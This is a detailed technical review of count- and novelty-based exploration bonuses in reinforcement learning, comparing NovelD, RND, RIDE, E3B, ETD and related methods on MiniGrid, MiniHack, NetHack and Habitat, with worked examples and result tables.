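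The results are good evidence that NovelD reduces an agent's preference for one corridor. They are weaker evidence about detachment, because Zhang and colleagues didn't check whether an agent that had left a frontier could find its way back. The agent could still forget the way, since NovelD doesn't keep an archive of routes as Go-Explore does.

A second test without a task reward used seven rooms connected by doors. The RND agent entered the second room earlier, but the NovelD agent had explored all seven rooms after 4.6 million steps. The RND agent was in the fifth room at that point and was still stuck there after 9.8 million steps. Heat maps showed that NovelD's largest bonuses followed the frontier of exploration from room to room, while RND's moved back and forth between neighbouring rooms. As the RND agent explored a new room, the bonus there fell until the bonus in the previous room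 was larger again.

However, RND doesn't always get stuck this early. In Raileanu and Rocktäschel's experiment, an RND agent reached the ninth of ten smaller rooms in a fixed maze after 50 million frames.

The four corridors and the seven rooms stayed the same in every episode, so the results show how NovelD explores a fixed environment but not whether it explores generated mazes the same way.

### Results in generated environments

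NovelD has been tested on changing layouts in MiniGrid and NetHack. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on twelve difficult MiniGrid tasks for 120 million steps, with four runs per method. NovelD solved all twelve tasks, RIDE solved six, and RND solved only the two easiest KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze tasks. The table shows the trained agents' average task return on some of these tasks.

| Task | NovelD | RIDE | RND |
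|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom, 12 large rooms | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| KeyCorridorS3R3 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| KeyCorridorS4R3 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| KeyCorridorS5R3 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| ObstructedMaze2Dlh | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ObstructedMaze2Dlhb | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| ObstructedMazeFull | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

Where RIDE succeeded, it earned about the same return as NovelD. NovelD did better in the larger mazes and in those where balls block the doors. An agent has to learn to move these balls even though the task doesn't reward it for doing so.

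Zhang and colleagues tried three bonus weights and three weights for encouraging varied actions with NovelD, but took the other methods' settings from earlier papers, which gives NovelD an advantage in the comparison. AMIGo, one of those methods, solved only one of the twelve tasks, but it had needed 500 million steps to do well in its inventors' experiments. A difference between 0.94 and 0 is too large to dismiss as noise, but better tuning might have helped some of the other methods.

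It is also unclear which learning algorithm produced these results. Zhang and colleagues write that they used PPO throughout, but *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) describes the original implementation as using IMPALA.

On NetHack, NovelD did better than RND and an agent without a bonus on all six tasks. Its lead was largest in a task that requires reaching a staircase with the agent's pet still alive. None of the agents found the Oracle, a character several levels down, though the NovelD agent wasted fewer moves. In NetHack, the first-visit rule used selected information, such as the agent's position and dungeon level, instead of the whole observation as in MiniGrid. The good results therefore depended partly on choosing what counts as a new state.

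NovelD also did well in Montezuma's Revenge, which has a fixed layout. It earned about 10,000 points after 2 billion frames, compared with about 6,700 for RND with a similar network, and found 23 rooms to RND's 17. Zhang and colleagues took RND's scores from its original paper, so differences in implementation may have contributed to the gap.

### Removing parts of the bonus

NovelD combines a difference in lifetime novelty with an episodic record, and either could explain its success. To separate their effects, Zhang and colleagues added the episodic first-visit rule to ordinary RND. The resulting agent learned KeyCorridorS4R3 and the task with seven larger rooms, both of which RND alone had failed. It still failed on KeyCorridorS5R3 and the task with twelve large rooms, which NovelD solved.

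The first-visit rule thus accounts for part of NovelD's improvement over RND, and the difference in novelty seems to matter most on harder tasks. This agrees with the comparison by Andres and colleagues, in which dividing RND's bonus by an episodic count was enough to make RND faster than RIDE on five easier tasks.

Removing either the first-visit rule or the clipping from NovelD also reduced its performance. Without clipping, the agent receives a penalty for every step from an unfamiliar state to a familiar one, which discourages it from backing out of a new dead end.

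### Does the bonus disappear?

Zhang and colleagues consider it an advantage over RIDE that NovelD's bonus vanishes after enough exploration. They are right for a fixed environment with a limited number of states. If the agent keeps visiting every state, each 1/N approaches zero, and so does the difference between any two of them. The total reward then approaches the task reward, and the agent no longer has a reason to make detours for the bonus.

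The argument depends on repeated visits, which an endless series of new maps may not provide. Suppose novelty is 1/N and no state ever recurs, so every state has a novelty of 1 when the agent reaches it. The bonus would then be 0 at every step if α = 1 and 0.5 at every step if α = 0.5, however long training lasted.

With RND, whether the bonus eventually vanishes in new rooms depends on how the predictor generalises. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the agent's limited view and the network's generalisation let similar states in different maps share their counts. If this doesn't work well, some bonus will remain, and the objection to RIDE's persistent bonus will also apply to NovelD.

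One experiment suggests that the bonus can disappear far too early. Zhang and colleagues changed the features that RND received as input. With features learned by ICM, or by a method that merges states differing only in irrelevant details, the agents earned no task reward. Zhang and colleagues think these features made all states look alike, so the predictor soon matched the random network everywhere and the bonus vanished when the agent had explored very little.

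In NetHack, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the predictor's training loss by 0.01 to slow its learning. They don't explain why, but a slower predictor makes the bonus last longer. Designers may therefore have to adjust the predictor so that the bonus lasts until the agent finds the goal.

Scaling can keep NovelD's bonus from fading, as it can with RIDE and RND. Zhang and colleagues didn't rescale the bonus, but Malegaonkar and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of its spread. That estimate shrinks along with the bonus, so dividing by it can offset the decline.

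### Later comparisons

In a 2026 study of memory, Malegaonkar and colleagues found that NovelD, unlike E3B, did not hurt performance overall when the agent was rewarded for each step of progress along the invisible path. The five networks with memory averaged a success of 0.512 with NovelD and 0.486 without a bonus. NovelD raised GatedDeltaNet's success from 0.67 to 0.82, but GRU's fell from 0.31 to 0.26.

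Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute NovelD's milder side effects to the first-visit rule, which limits the bonus to a few steps. But the side effects may have been milder simply because NovelD's bonus was weaker. They chose the bonus weight by testing E3B and used the same weight for NovelD. In the version of the task that penalized wrong steps, NovelD's average bonus per step was about a ninth of E3B's.

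*CIG* (2026) gives a reason for caution about multiplying lifetime and episodic novelty, as NovelD does. On generated MultiRoom and KeyCorridor tasks, the lifetime bonus P2E worked better alone than when multiplied by the episodic bonus E3B. This is only indirect evidence about NovelD, because NovelD's first-visit rule either keeps the lifetime bonus unchanged or removes it.

*Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the most thorough of these comparisons on MiniGrid. It tuned NovelD and six other existing bonuses separately and tested them with PPO on eight difficult tasks with generated layouts, using five runs per method. NovelD was the best of the existing methods. The paper's own bonus, ETD, estimates how many steps separate a new state from the nearest one already visited in the episode. In ObstructedMaze-Full, ETD reached a near-optimal return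 within 20 million steps, about half as many as NovelD needed.

These results help show what each part of NovelD contributes. RND alone hardly worked, and the episodic count alone succeeded on some maps but performed much worse than NovelD overall. Jiang and colleagues tuned each method, so poor settings are less likely to explain these gaps than those in the original comparison.

Wang et al. (2023), in *Revisiting Intrinsic Reward for Exploration in Procedurally Generated Environments*, found instead that episodic bonuses alone could match or exceed the best earlier methods, while lifetime bonuses alone led to hardly any progress. Both studies found that lifetime novelty is not enough by itself, but they differ on whether it adds much to episodic novelty. The answer could depend on both the tasks and the exact form of the episodic bonus. Wang et al. also found that lifetime bonuses did not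 accurately reflect how novel a state was, which would make the difference between two such values unreliable.

Researchers also disagree about how well NovelD copes with randomness. The 2020 paper lists the noisy-TV problem as a weakness and suggests it may explain poor results in a task with moving obstacles. The 2021 paper reports that NovelD still did well when blocks in MiniGrid changed colour at every step. Jiang and colleagues added random noise to every number in the observation, and NovelD failed completely on a task it had learned without the noise. Views with changing colours can recur, but continuous noise makes every observation new. The first-visit rule then excludes nothing, as happens when observations contain a clock.

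Some differences between studies may arise because they use the name NovelD for different bonuses. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* replaces the first-visit rule with division by the square root of an episodic count, as in RIDE. If crossing the frontier gives a bonus of 1, ten crossings in one episode would give a total of 1 under the original rule and about 5 under the replacement.

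That version also counts only the agent's position, whereas the original MiniGrid version counts whole observations. An agent that opens a door without moving gets a new observation but stays in the same position. The original version can therefore give the full bonus for opening the door, while the position-based version reduces the bonus because it counts the step as a repeat visit.

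## Deciding when two states count as the same

Every count depends on a rule for when two states are the same. Counting whole observations works in MiniGrid because the observations are simple and often repeat. In richer environments, the choice of rule can determine whether the agent learns at all.

### Removing the episodic count

In 2022, Henaff and colleagues tested how much RIDE, NovelD and AGAC, three bonuses for procedurally generated environments, depend on their episodic counts. AGAC trains a second policy to imitate the agent's own and gives the agent a bonus for actions the imitator doesn't predict. It also adds an episodic count bonus proportional to 1/√Nₑ.

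Henaff and colleagues ran each method's published code on a MiniGrid task, with and without the count. All three methods failed to learn without it. Results were similar on other MiniGrid tasks, except that RIDE still learned ObstructedMaze2Dlh without the count, though much more slowly.

They kept the default settings, which the methods' inventors had chosen with the count in place. Without its first-visit rule, NovelD gives a bonus on many more steps, so the default bonus weight may have been too large. Earlier experiments had also found that RIDE could solve easier tasks without the count, so the result is strongest for harder tasks. It is still surprising, because the inventors had presented the count as a minor addition.

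### Positions, messages and a clock

In MiniHack, each observation includes a clock, which makes almost every observation unique, so NovelD's first-visit rule excludes almost nothing. (The clock stops when the agent walks into a wall or looks through its inventory, but this is relatively rare.) Standard NovelD failed on 14 of the 16 MiniHack tasks that Henaff and colleagues used.

They then changed what NovelD counts. Nine of the tasks mainly require navigation, and the other seven require the agent to pick up and use objects. Counting positions worked very well on the navigation tasks but failed on all seven object tasks. Counting the game's text messages had the opposite result.

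In one of the skill tasks, the agent has to walk to a wand, pick it up, choose the "zap" command, select the wand and choose a direction. It stays in the same position after reaching the wand, so a position count gives no bonus for the remaining steps, while nearly every correct step produces a new message, such as a question about which object to zap. But in a maze with lava, the only message may be that the agent has walked into a wall, so a message count gives no bonus for exploring further.

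A small change to a task can make a count-based bonus stop working. In MiniHack, opening a door produces a message, which helps an agent that counts messages move from room to room. Henaff and colleagues built versions in which all the doors were already open, and this could make the agent fail completely.

An agent that counted states by the picture of the map had the opposite problem. It solved a six-room lava task with open doors but failed when the doors started closed. With five doors, each open or closed, the same position can count as up to 2⁵ = 32 different states. Each time the agent opened a door, it could collect new bonuses in places it had already explored.

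Better counts did not make every method work. When Henaff and colleagues made RIDE count positions or messages, it earned no reward on either of two tasks, with six bonus weights and three runs.

### How E3B works

E3B replaces exact counts with a measure of how much a state's features differ from those seen earlier in the episode. Henaff and colleagues designed it so that nobody has to decide in advance whether positions or messages matter. It works as follows:

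1. A feature map φ turns the whole observation into a vector, typically of between 256 and 1,024 numbers. An inverse dynamics model trains φ, as in ICM and RIDE, but there is no forward model.
2. A matrix C records the features of the episode's earlier states: C = Σφφᵀ + λI. Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that ensures C always has an inverse.
3. The agent receives the bonus b = φᵀC⁻¹φ for the new state.
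4. The new state's features enter C, and C returns to λI when the next episode begins.

This becomes a count bonus if φ is one-hot, meaning that each state's feature vector has a 1 in a coordinate unique to that state and 0 everywhere else. Each visit then adds 1 to a single diagonal entry of C, and the bonus for a state with n earlier visits is 1/(n + λ), or about 1/n when λ is small.

Suppose φ has only two coordinates, λ is 0.1, and the agent has visited a state with features (1, 0) three times. The diagonal of C is then 3.1 and 0.1, and the next state earns one of these bonuses:

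| Features of the next state | Calculation | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/3.1 | 0.32 |
| (0, 1) | 1/0.1 | 10 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.64/3.1 + 0.36/0.1 | 3.8 |
| (2, 0) | 4/3.1 | 1.3 |

The third state partly resembles the earlier ones, so it earns an intermediate bonus, which an exact count cannot give. The last row shows the side effect that doubling the length of a feature vector quadruples its bonus, even if its direction is familiar.

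E3B can also treat a new combination of familiar features as familiar. After 100 visits each to states with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), a state with features (0.71, 0.71) earns a bonus of only 0.01, although the agent has never seen it.

With one-hot features and λ = 0.1, the first visit to a state earns a bonus of 10, the second 0.91 and the third 0.48, which is close to rewarding only first visits. With λ = 1, the bonus falls more gently, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.33. In MiniHack, Henaff and colleagues found no significant difference between λ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so the steepness seems to matter little there.

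Inverting a matrix with d rows takes on the order of d³ operations, which is slow if the agent has to do it at every step. E3B instead updates the inverse directly. It calculates u = C⁻¹φ and then replaces C⁻¹ with

C⁻¹ − uuᵀ/(1 + b)

which takes on the order of d² operations. In the example, a fourth visit to (1, 0) gives u = (0.32, 0) and b = 0.32, and the first entry of C⁻¹ falls from 0.32 to 0.24. That is 1/4.1, exactly what inverting the new C would give. The shortcut made the calculation about three times as fast. E3B still took 1.5 to 2 times as long to run as the other methods, which Henaff and colleagues attribute to running φ's network on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics card.

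### Results in MiniHack and Habitat

Henaff and colleagues trained agents on the 16 MiniHack tasks for 50 million steps, with five runs per method. E3B had the best overall results on all three summary measures, by a significant margin. It did well on both navigation and skill tasks, even though it received the whole observation, including the clock. They also tried several bonus weights for NovelD, RIDE and ICM, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

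However, Henaff and colleagues had to limit the skill tasks to a hand-picked set of useful actions, even though E3B needed no hand-picked features. These tasks normally offer 78 actions, and every method, including E3B, failed when all of them were available. Many useless actions produce their own messages. For example, if the agent tries to pay when no shopkeeper is present, the game displays a message saying so. The E3B agent learned to perform such actions one after another.

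They also changed one part of E3B at a time:

- **Random features:** φ was a network with fixed random weights.
- **Policy features:** φ shared its weights with the network that chose the agent's actions.
- **No episodic reset:** C covered all of training instead of the current episode.

All three versions did significantly worse than the full method. The poor result with random features shows that the formula isn't enough by itself, probably because a random network isn't trained to ignore the clock. The third version is more direct evidence for episodic novelty than most comparisons between methods, because it used the same formula and the same kind of features as the full method.

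In Habitat, Henaff and colleagues trained agents on the bonus alone, in 800 scanned indoor spaces. The agents received colour and depth images, their coordinates and their compass heading. After 225 million steps, the researchers tested the agents in spaces they had never seen and measured coverage, the share of the total area that came into an agent's line of sight. Across three training runs per method, E3B covered significantly more than ICM, RND, NovelD and two agents that acted at random.

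The comparison may be somewhat unfair to NovelD. Counting full images was too slow, so NovelD counted combinations of a small sample of each image's pixels and the agent's coordinates and heading. These combinations would rarely repeat, so its first-visit rule probably had little effect. A version that counted rounded positions, as in MiniHack, would have been a stronger baseline. E3B may also have relied on the coordinates, since a change in them shows that the agent has moved forward. The test therefore doesn't establish that E3B learned to recognise places from images alone.

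### What inverse-dynamics features miss

An inverse dynamics model lets φ ignore whatever doesn't help identify the agent's last action, which may include things that matter.

Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate ten steps later. The lever's movement identifies the action, so φ should represent that movement. When the gate opens, however, the agent may be walking or turning, and the gate doesn't help the model predict which. If φ ignores the gate, the agent gets no extra bonus for finding it open, even though the agent's earlier action opened it.

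The model may not need the agent's exact position, either. Suppose each move changes one of the agent's coordinates by 1. The remainders after dividing both coordinates by 3 are then enough to identify every move. But a feature map that keeps only these remainders produces just nine different vectors for a grid of 100 by 100 cells, so E3B's bonus would soon become small across the whole grid. A neural network is unlikely to learn exactly these features, but the training objective doesn't rule them out.

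Jiang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a spiral maze of 17 by 17 cells. They trained φ on 100 episodes of 50 steps and found that the distances between its vectors didn't increase smoothly with the length of the path between two places. Two states with similar features may therefore be far apart. E3B might still explore the maze well, because a bonus can work without measuring path length.

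The useless MiniHack actions show the opposite weakness. A message about a missing shopkeeper identifies the agent's action almost perfectly, so training an inverse dynamics model encourages φ to represent the message. The training objective favors features that the agent affects, without distinguishing useful effects from useless ones.

### Descriptions in words

Another approach treats states as the same if they have the same description. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu et al., 2022) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette in a large house. A bonus based on position counts rewards the agent for visiting every room, when it should stay in the kitchen and use the stove.

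Their method L-NovelD adds a second NovelD bonus, calculated from a text description of the state. It also keeps the original bonus, because descriptions may be rare and the agent first has to reach the places where they appear. They also adapted AMIGo, in which a second network, the teacher, sets goals for the agent. In their version, L-AMIGo, the goals are descriptions such as "open the door" instead of positions.

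Mu and colleagues compared the methods on 13 MiniGrid and MiniHack tasks, with five runs each. L-NovelD's overall score was 85% higher than NovelD's, and L-AMIGo's was 47% higher than AMIGo's. The advantage generally grew with environment size. A larger maze has many more positions but hardly any more kinds of events, so the number of descriptions stays about the same.

Most of the descriptions were irrelevant to the task. In MiniGrid, an agent needed only about 6 to 12 of the 652 possible descriptions for any one task. Giving a fixed reward for every description failed, so the agents needed some measure of novelty or difficulty to benefit from them.

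Mu and colleagues replaced each message with an arbitrary number to test whether the meaning of the words mattered. L-NovelD did about as well as before, so its main benefit came from grouping states together, which a good feature map also does for a count. L-AMIGo did 32% better with real words than with numbers, perhaps because an agent that has learned to go to a yellow door can more easily learn to go to a red one.

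These gains depend on accurate descriptions from the environment. NetHack already contains messages, but in MiniGrid a separate program generated messages for events such as picking up a key. A designer who writes such a program has already decided which events might matter. An agent viewing a house through a camera would need another model to produce the descriptions, and that model's mistakes would affect the bonus.

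### Distance in time

Other methods compare a new state with each earlier state in the episode and base the bonus on the closest match. DEIR (Wan and colleagues, 2023) learns its features by training a network to classify two states and an action as a real step or a mismatched one. For each earlier state, it divides the squared distance between that state's features and the new state's features by a distance between the outputs of a recurrent network. The bonus is the smallest result.

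In Jiang and colleagues' tests on eight MiniGrid tasks, DEIR and E3B performed relatively well, but neither matched NovelD. The team couldn't fully reproduce DEIR's published result on the largest maze, so their comparison may understate its performance.

Their own method, ETD, uses travel time instead. If H is the number of steps the agent needs to reach state y from state x, the distance is

d(x, y) = −log E[γᴴ]

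where E is the average over possible journeys. With γ = 0.99, a journey that always takes ten steps has a distance of 0.10. If the agent gets there in one step half the time and otherwise never arrives, the distance is 0.70, the same as for a certain journey of 70 steps.

Jiang and colleagues estimate this distance by training a network to distinguish pairs of states from the same episode from pairs matched at random. The bonus is the distance from the current state to the closest earlier one, so it is zero if the agent returns to a state it has already visited.

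In the spiral maze, these distances closely followed the true path lengths. This comparison favours ETD, the only compared method designed to measure path length. A fairer test kept ETD's bonus rule but replaced its distance with one based on inverse-dynamics features or on DEIR's features. On DoorKey-16x16, the choice of distance made little difference. On ObstructedMaze-1Q, which has more kinds of object, ETD's distance worked best. ETD also matched or outperformed NovelD and DEIR in generated 3D mazes and in Crafter, a survival game with generated worlds, where the agents saw only images.

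A state that takes a long time to reach isn't necessarily useful to explore. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) gives a small example in which an agent chooses between two branches. It moves quickly along one, but tends to get stuck at each point along the other. ETD's agent chooses the slow branch because the states there are far apart in time. The example is artificial, and the paper uses it to argue for a rival bonus, but the same preference could draw an agent towards anything that is slow or difficult to do.

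Jiang and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. If the agent can never get from one state to another, the distance between them is infinite.

### Features from a pretrained network

A designer can also use features that a network has learned from other data. Andres and Del Ser (2024), in *Fostering Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning with Pretrained Foundation Models*, tested this with CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. They followed the earlier FoMoRL method, which calculates RIDE's bonus from CLIP's features without retraining them.

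The table shows how many million steps the agents needed to learn the best policy. The bonus used the whole map, while the policy used only the agent's partial view.

| Task | RIDE | RIDE without count | CLIP | CLIP without count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 small rooms | 0.93 | 3.19 | 0.58 | 14.92 |
| 7 larger rooms | failed | failed | 2.80 | 11.89 |
| 12 large rooms | failed | failed | 4.06 | 25.32 |
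| KeyCorridorS3R3 | 2.07 | 5.27 | 5.13 | 7.12 |
| KeyCorridorS4R3 | 7.92 | 11.95 | 8.15 | failed |
| ObstructedMaze2Dlh | 29.02 | 24.76 | 16.53 | 15.54 |

CLIP's features worked better in the room-crossing tasks and ObstructedMaze2Dlh, while RIDE's own worked better in the KeyCorridor tasks. Andres and Del Ser suggest that the variety of objects in KeyCorridor helps RIDE learn good features, whereas CLIP's cannot adapt. But CLIP's advantage in the larger rooms may partly reflect a weak RIDE baseline, because in an earlier study that Andres co-wrote, RIDE solved the seven larger rooms in 4 million steps.

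CLIP also needed a view of the whole map. With only the agent's partial view, it failed on both of the larger room-crossing tasks. A designer can supply the whole map when training in a simulator, but a robot in an unfamiliar house doesn't have one.

The episodic count still mattered with pretrained features. Without it, CLIP needed about 26 times as many steps in the small rooms and failed on KeyCorridorS4R3. On ObstructedMaze2Dlh, however, both methods were slightly faster without the count. Better features can reduce the need for a count in some tasks, but they don't replace it in general.

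### Noisy observations

Measuring how similar observations are, instead of counting exact matches, should help when noise makes every observation unique. Jiang and colleagues also ran E3B, DEIR and ETD in the noisy version of MiniGrid where NovelD had failed. E3B and DEIR still worked reasonably well, and ETD did best.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* criticises similarity-based bonuses for rewarding noise while the episode's memory is sparse. It instead proposes learning progress monitoring (LPM), which gives the agent a bonus when its predictions improve. Random noise never becomes easier to predict, so the agent should get no bonus for it in the long run.

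One test used images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image again, while an image of a 1 led to a random image of another digit. LPM's bonus fell to about zero for both after roughly 150 steps, but ETD kept giving a larger bonus for the random images. The agent is unlikely to reach any particular random image, so each one counts as far away under ETD's distance measure.

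In another test, agents explored MountainCar, a simulation in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. The noisy version had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of 100 regions of position and speed that the agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% |
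| ETD | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |

ICM's collapse shows how much the source of the noise matters. Jiang and colleagues added noise regardless of what the agent did, so representing it would not help an inverse dynamics model predict the agent's actions. In MountainCar, the agent triggered the noise with an extra control, so the random numbers clearly indicated that it had used that control. RIDE still worked with a ball that changed colour when the agent acted, but that ball had only a few possible colours.

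These results show that ETD is vulnerable to noise, but they don't show that a sparse memory is the reason. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* didn't measure how the bonus for noise changes as the memory fills up, and with the digits ETD's preference for noise lasted throughout the test. E3B wasn't among the methods tested.

E3B's formula suggests that the criticism could apply to it. Suppose λ is 0.1 and noise gives each observation a random feature vector of length 1 with 512 coordinates. After 200 steps, the earlier vectors span at most 200 dimensions, so on average at least 312/512 of each new vector's squared length lies outside them. The average bonus would still be more than 6, compared with 10 at the start of the episode. In an episode of this length, protection against noise therefore has to come from φ.

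## How much the environments share, and which novelty suits them

Once a designer has chosen a feature map, the agent can count features over all of training or only within the current episode. Henaff and colleagues (2023) compared the lifetime count bonus with the episodic first-visit bonus while varying how much the environments had in common. They attribute the results to whether the same features lead to reward in every environment.

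### From one map to an unlimited number

The main test used MiniHack's six-room task with lava walls, and both bonuses were based on position counts. Henaff and colleagues drew each episode's map at random from a set and varied the set's size. The table shows the average return over five runs and the spread between runs.

| Number of maps | Lifetime bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.83 ± 0.23 |
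| 3 | 0.59 ± 0.32 | 0.92 ± 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.23 ± 0.39 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.17 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.87 ± 0.10 |

The lifetime bonus was already unreliable with three maps and hardly worked with ten. The episodic bonus shows no steady decline as the number of maps grows, and its dip at ten maps is within the spread between runs. Its success shows that the learning algorithm and policy network could handle many maps.

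Two other room-crossing tasks gave similar results. In one, the agent has to kick down locked doors. Going from one map to an unlimited number lowered its return with the lifetime bonus from 0.72 to −0.23, but its return with the episodic bonus only from 0.95 to 0.93. In the other, which adds monsters to the lava rooms, the same change lowered the return with the lifetime bonus from 0.99 to 0.00, while the return with the episodic bonus stayed at about 0.75.

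### Dead-end corridors

An episodic bonus can fail where a lifetime bonus works. Henaff and colleagues give the example of a fixed environment with several corridors, only one of which leads to a reward, and episodes just long enough to cross one corridor.

Suppose there are ten corridors of 20 squares each, and only one has the reward. With an episodic bonus, every full crossing earns 20, no matter which corridor it is or how often the agent has crossed it before. Once the agent has learned to cross one corridor, the bonus gives it no reason to try another, so the chance that it has settled on the right one is 1 in 10. With a lifetime bonus, the hundredth crossing of a corridor earns only 20 × 0.1 = 2, while the first crossing of a new one earns 20, so the agent has a reason to move on until it finds the reward.

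They tested this on a fixed map of MiniHack's Corridors task, where the agent probably has to explore several dead ends before it finds the exit. The lifetime bonus scored 0.96 ± 0.03 and the episodic bonus 0.10 ± 0.68. The large spread means the episodic bonus worked in some runs and failed in others, as expected if success depends on which corridor the agent happens to learn first.

The episodic bonus fails in this example because the time limit keeps the agent from crossing all ten corridors in one episode. With enough time, the bonus would reward the agent for crossing them all, and the agent would find the goal. An episodic bonus can therefore work on a fixed map, as it did on the single map of lava rooms, where it scored 0.83.

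### Counting messages instead of positions

A lifetime bonus can also work when no map repeats. In MiniHack's KeyRoom task, the agent must find a key to open a small room containing the exit. The locations of the agent, key, room, door and exit change from episode to episode. The agent didn't solve this task with either a lifetime or an episodic bonus based on position counts. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages instead, the agent scored 0.97 with the lifetime bonus and 0.89 with the episodic bonus.

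In the room-crossing task with an unlimited number of maps, counting messages also raised the lifetime bonus's return from 0.00 to 0.99. A message such as "The door opens!" indicates progress in every map, whereas a position that was near the goal in one map may be a dead end in the next. If the agent has seen a blank message ten million times and the door message 10,000 times, the bonus for opening a door is about 32 times the bonus for an uneventful step, even in a new map.

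The episodic bonus did worse with messages than with positions in this task, at 0.59 ± 0.49. This may be because the bonus rewards each message only once per episode, though the study doesn't test this. The first door earns a bonus of 1, but the next four produce the same message and earn nothing.

### The value of a feature

To explain these results, Henaff and colleagues define a value function over features. They write the feature map as ψ, the set of its possible outputs as Z, and the return that the best policy can expect from a state s as V\*(s). In context c, the value of a feature z is

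V\*ψ,c(z) = inf V\*(s), taken over all states s that the agent can reach in context c and for which ψ(s) = z

The infimum, written inf, is the greatest lower bound. When only finitely many states share a feature, it is the lowest of their values. Suppose a blank message can appear either two or 30 steps from the goal. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, these states have values of 0.81 and 0.04, so the blank message has a value of at most 0.04. If the definition used the highest value instead, the blank message would look valuable, although an agent gains nothing by seeking it out. The infimum ensures that if a feature has a high value, so does every state with that feature.

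When ψ gives the agent's position in the lava rooms, this function is high near the goal and falls with distance from it. It changes from map to map because the goal and the walls move. When ψ gives the message in KeyRoom, the function is highest for messages that can appear only after the door has been opened, lower for messages about the key, and lowest for the rest. That order stays much the same in every map.

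The argument about lifetime bonuses then runs as follows:

1. A lifetime bonus falls wherever the agent has already been, so it leads the agent through a series of policies that visit different parts of Z.
2. If V\*ψ,c varies little between contexts, the same features are valuable in all of them.
3. One of the policies will therefore eventually visit features that have a high value in every context.
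4. Because of the infimum, the states with those features also have a high value, so the agent earns a high return in every context.
5. If V\*ψ,c varies a lot, the valuable features in a new context may be ones whose bonus the agent has already used up. The bonus no longer leads the agent there, and it misses the goal.

An episodic bonus instead encourages the agent to cover all of Z in every episode. An agent that succeeds will pass through the valuable part wherever it is, but covering everything is harder and may be impossible in the time available, as with the corridors.

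The argument also assumes that some features have close to the highest possible value. Without this assumption, a designer could give every state the same feature. The value function might then vary little between contexts, but a bonus based on that feature could not guide the agent.

It isn't clear that messages in the room-crossing task satisfy this assumption. The door message appears at every door, so the infimum is at most the value of opening the first one, which is farthest from the goal. Henaff and colleagues still count the message as high-value because it indicates progress, so their example fits the idea behind the definition better than the definition itself.

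### Evidence for the explanation

Henaff and colleagues argue for their account but don't prove it, and they leave to future work formal bounds on how much experience each bonus needs. The step from a high value to a high return is a weak point, because V\* is the return of the best policy, and an agent can reach a valuable state without knowing what to do next. In KeyRoom, for example, an agent that has found the key still has to learn to take it to the door.

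They did measure how much the value function varies, using the average cosine similarity between the functions for two randomly drawn contexts. It is 1 if the two functions have the same shape and close to 0 if they are high in different places. With an unlimited number of maps, the results were:

| Task and feature | Average similarity | Return with lifetime bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Lava rooms, positions | 0.198 | 0.00 |
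| Lava rooms, messages | 0.951 | 0.99 |
| KeyRoom, messages | 0.991 | 0.97 |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the account, because they involve the same task and differ only in what the bonus counts. But three settings are too few to establish a general rule.

The study also compares similarity and return for different numbers of maps. For positions in 1, 3, 5, 10 and unlimited maps, the average similarity was 1.000, 0.465, 0.358, 0.278 and 0.198, so it fell along with the lifetime bonus's return. This looks like further support, but the three middle values follow from the number of maps alone. Two random draws from a set of three maps give the same map one time in three, with a similarity of 1. If different maps have an average similarity of 0.198, the overall average is

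1/3 + 2/3 × 0.198 = 0.465

The same calculation gives 0.358 for five maps and 0.278 for ten. The comparison therefore confirms the known result that the lifetime bonus does worse with more maps, but it does not show that variation in the value function is the reason.

A designer also can't usually calculate V\* without solving the task. For positions, Henaff and colleagues could use the length of the shortest path to the goal. They suggest that designers who know a task well enough estimate the variation, then choose a lifetime bonus if it is small or an episodic bonus if it is large. The variation may be hard to predict with complex environments or learned features, so they combined the two bonuses.

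### Multiplying and adding bonuses

The simplest combination multiplies the two count bonuses, so that the agent earns 1/√N on its first visit in an episode and nothing on later visits. This product came close to the better of the two bonuses in every setting, and in KeyRoom it slightly exceeded both:

| Task | Feature | Lifetime | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava rooms, unlimited maps | Position | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
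| Corridors, one map | Position | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| KeyRoom, unlimited maps | Message | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Lava rooms, unlimited maps | Message | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

In the corridor example, every step of a crossing is a first visit in that episode, so the product equals the lifetime bonus and sends the agent to less familiar corridors. In the lava rooms, position counts become roughly equal across the map over many episodes. The lifetime bonus is then nearly the same everywhere, which makes it useless alone, but multiplying by it does little more than scale the episodic bonus by a small constant. The small scale matters less because Henaff and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of its spread.

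They then tested learned bonuses, which don't require the designer to pick out positions or messages. On the 16 MiniHack tasks from the E3B study, they combined E3B's bonus with lifetime bonuses from RND, NovelD and AGAC. Adding any of these to E3B's bonus brought no meaningful improvement. Multiplying E3B's bonus by RND's or NovelD's gave a large and statistically significant improvement in the median and in the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results. RND's and NovelD's bonuses differed little in these experiments because NovelD's α was only 0.1.

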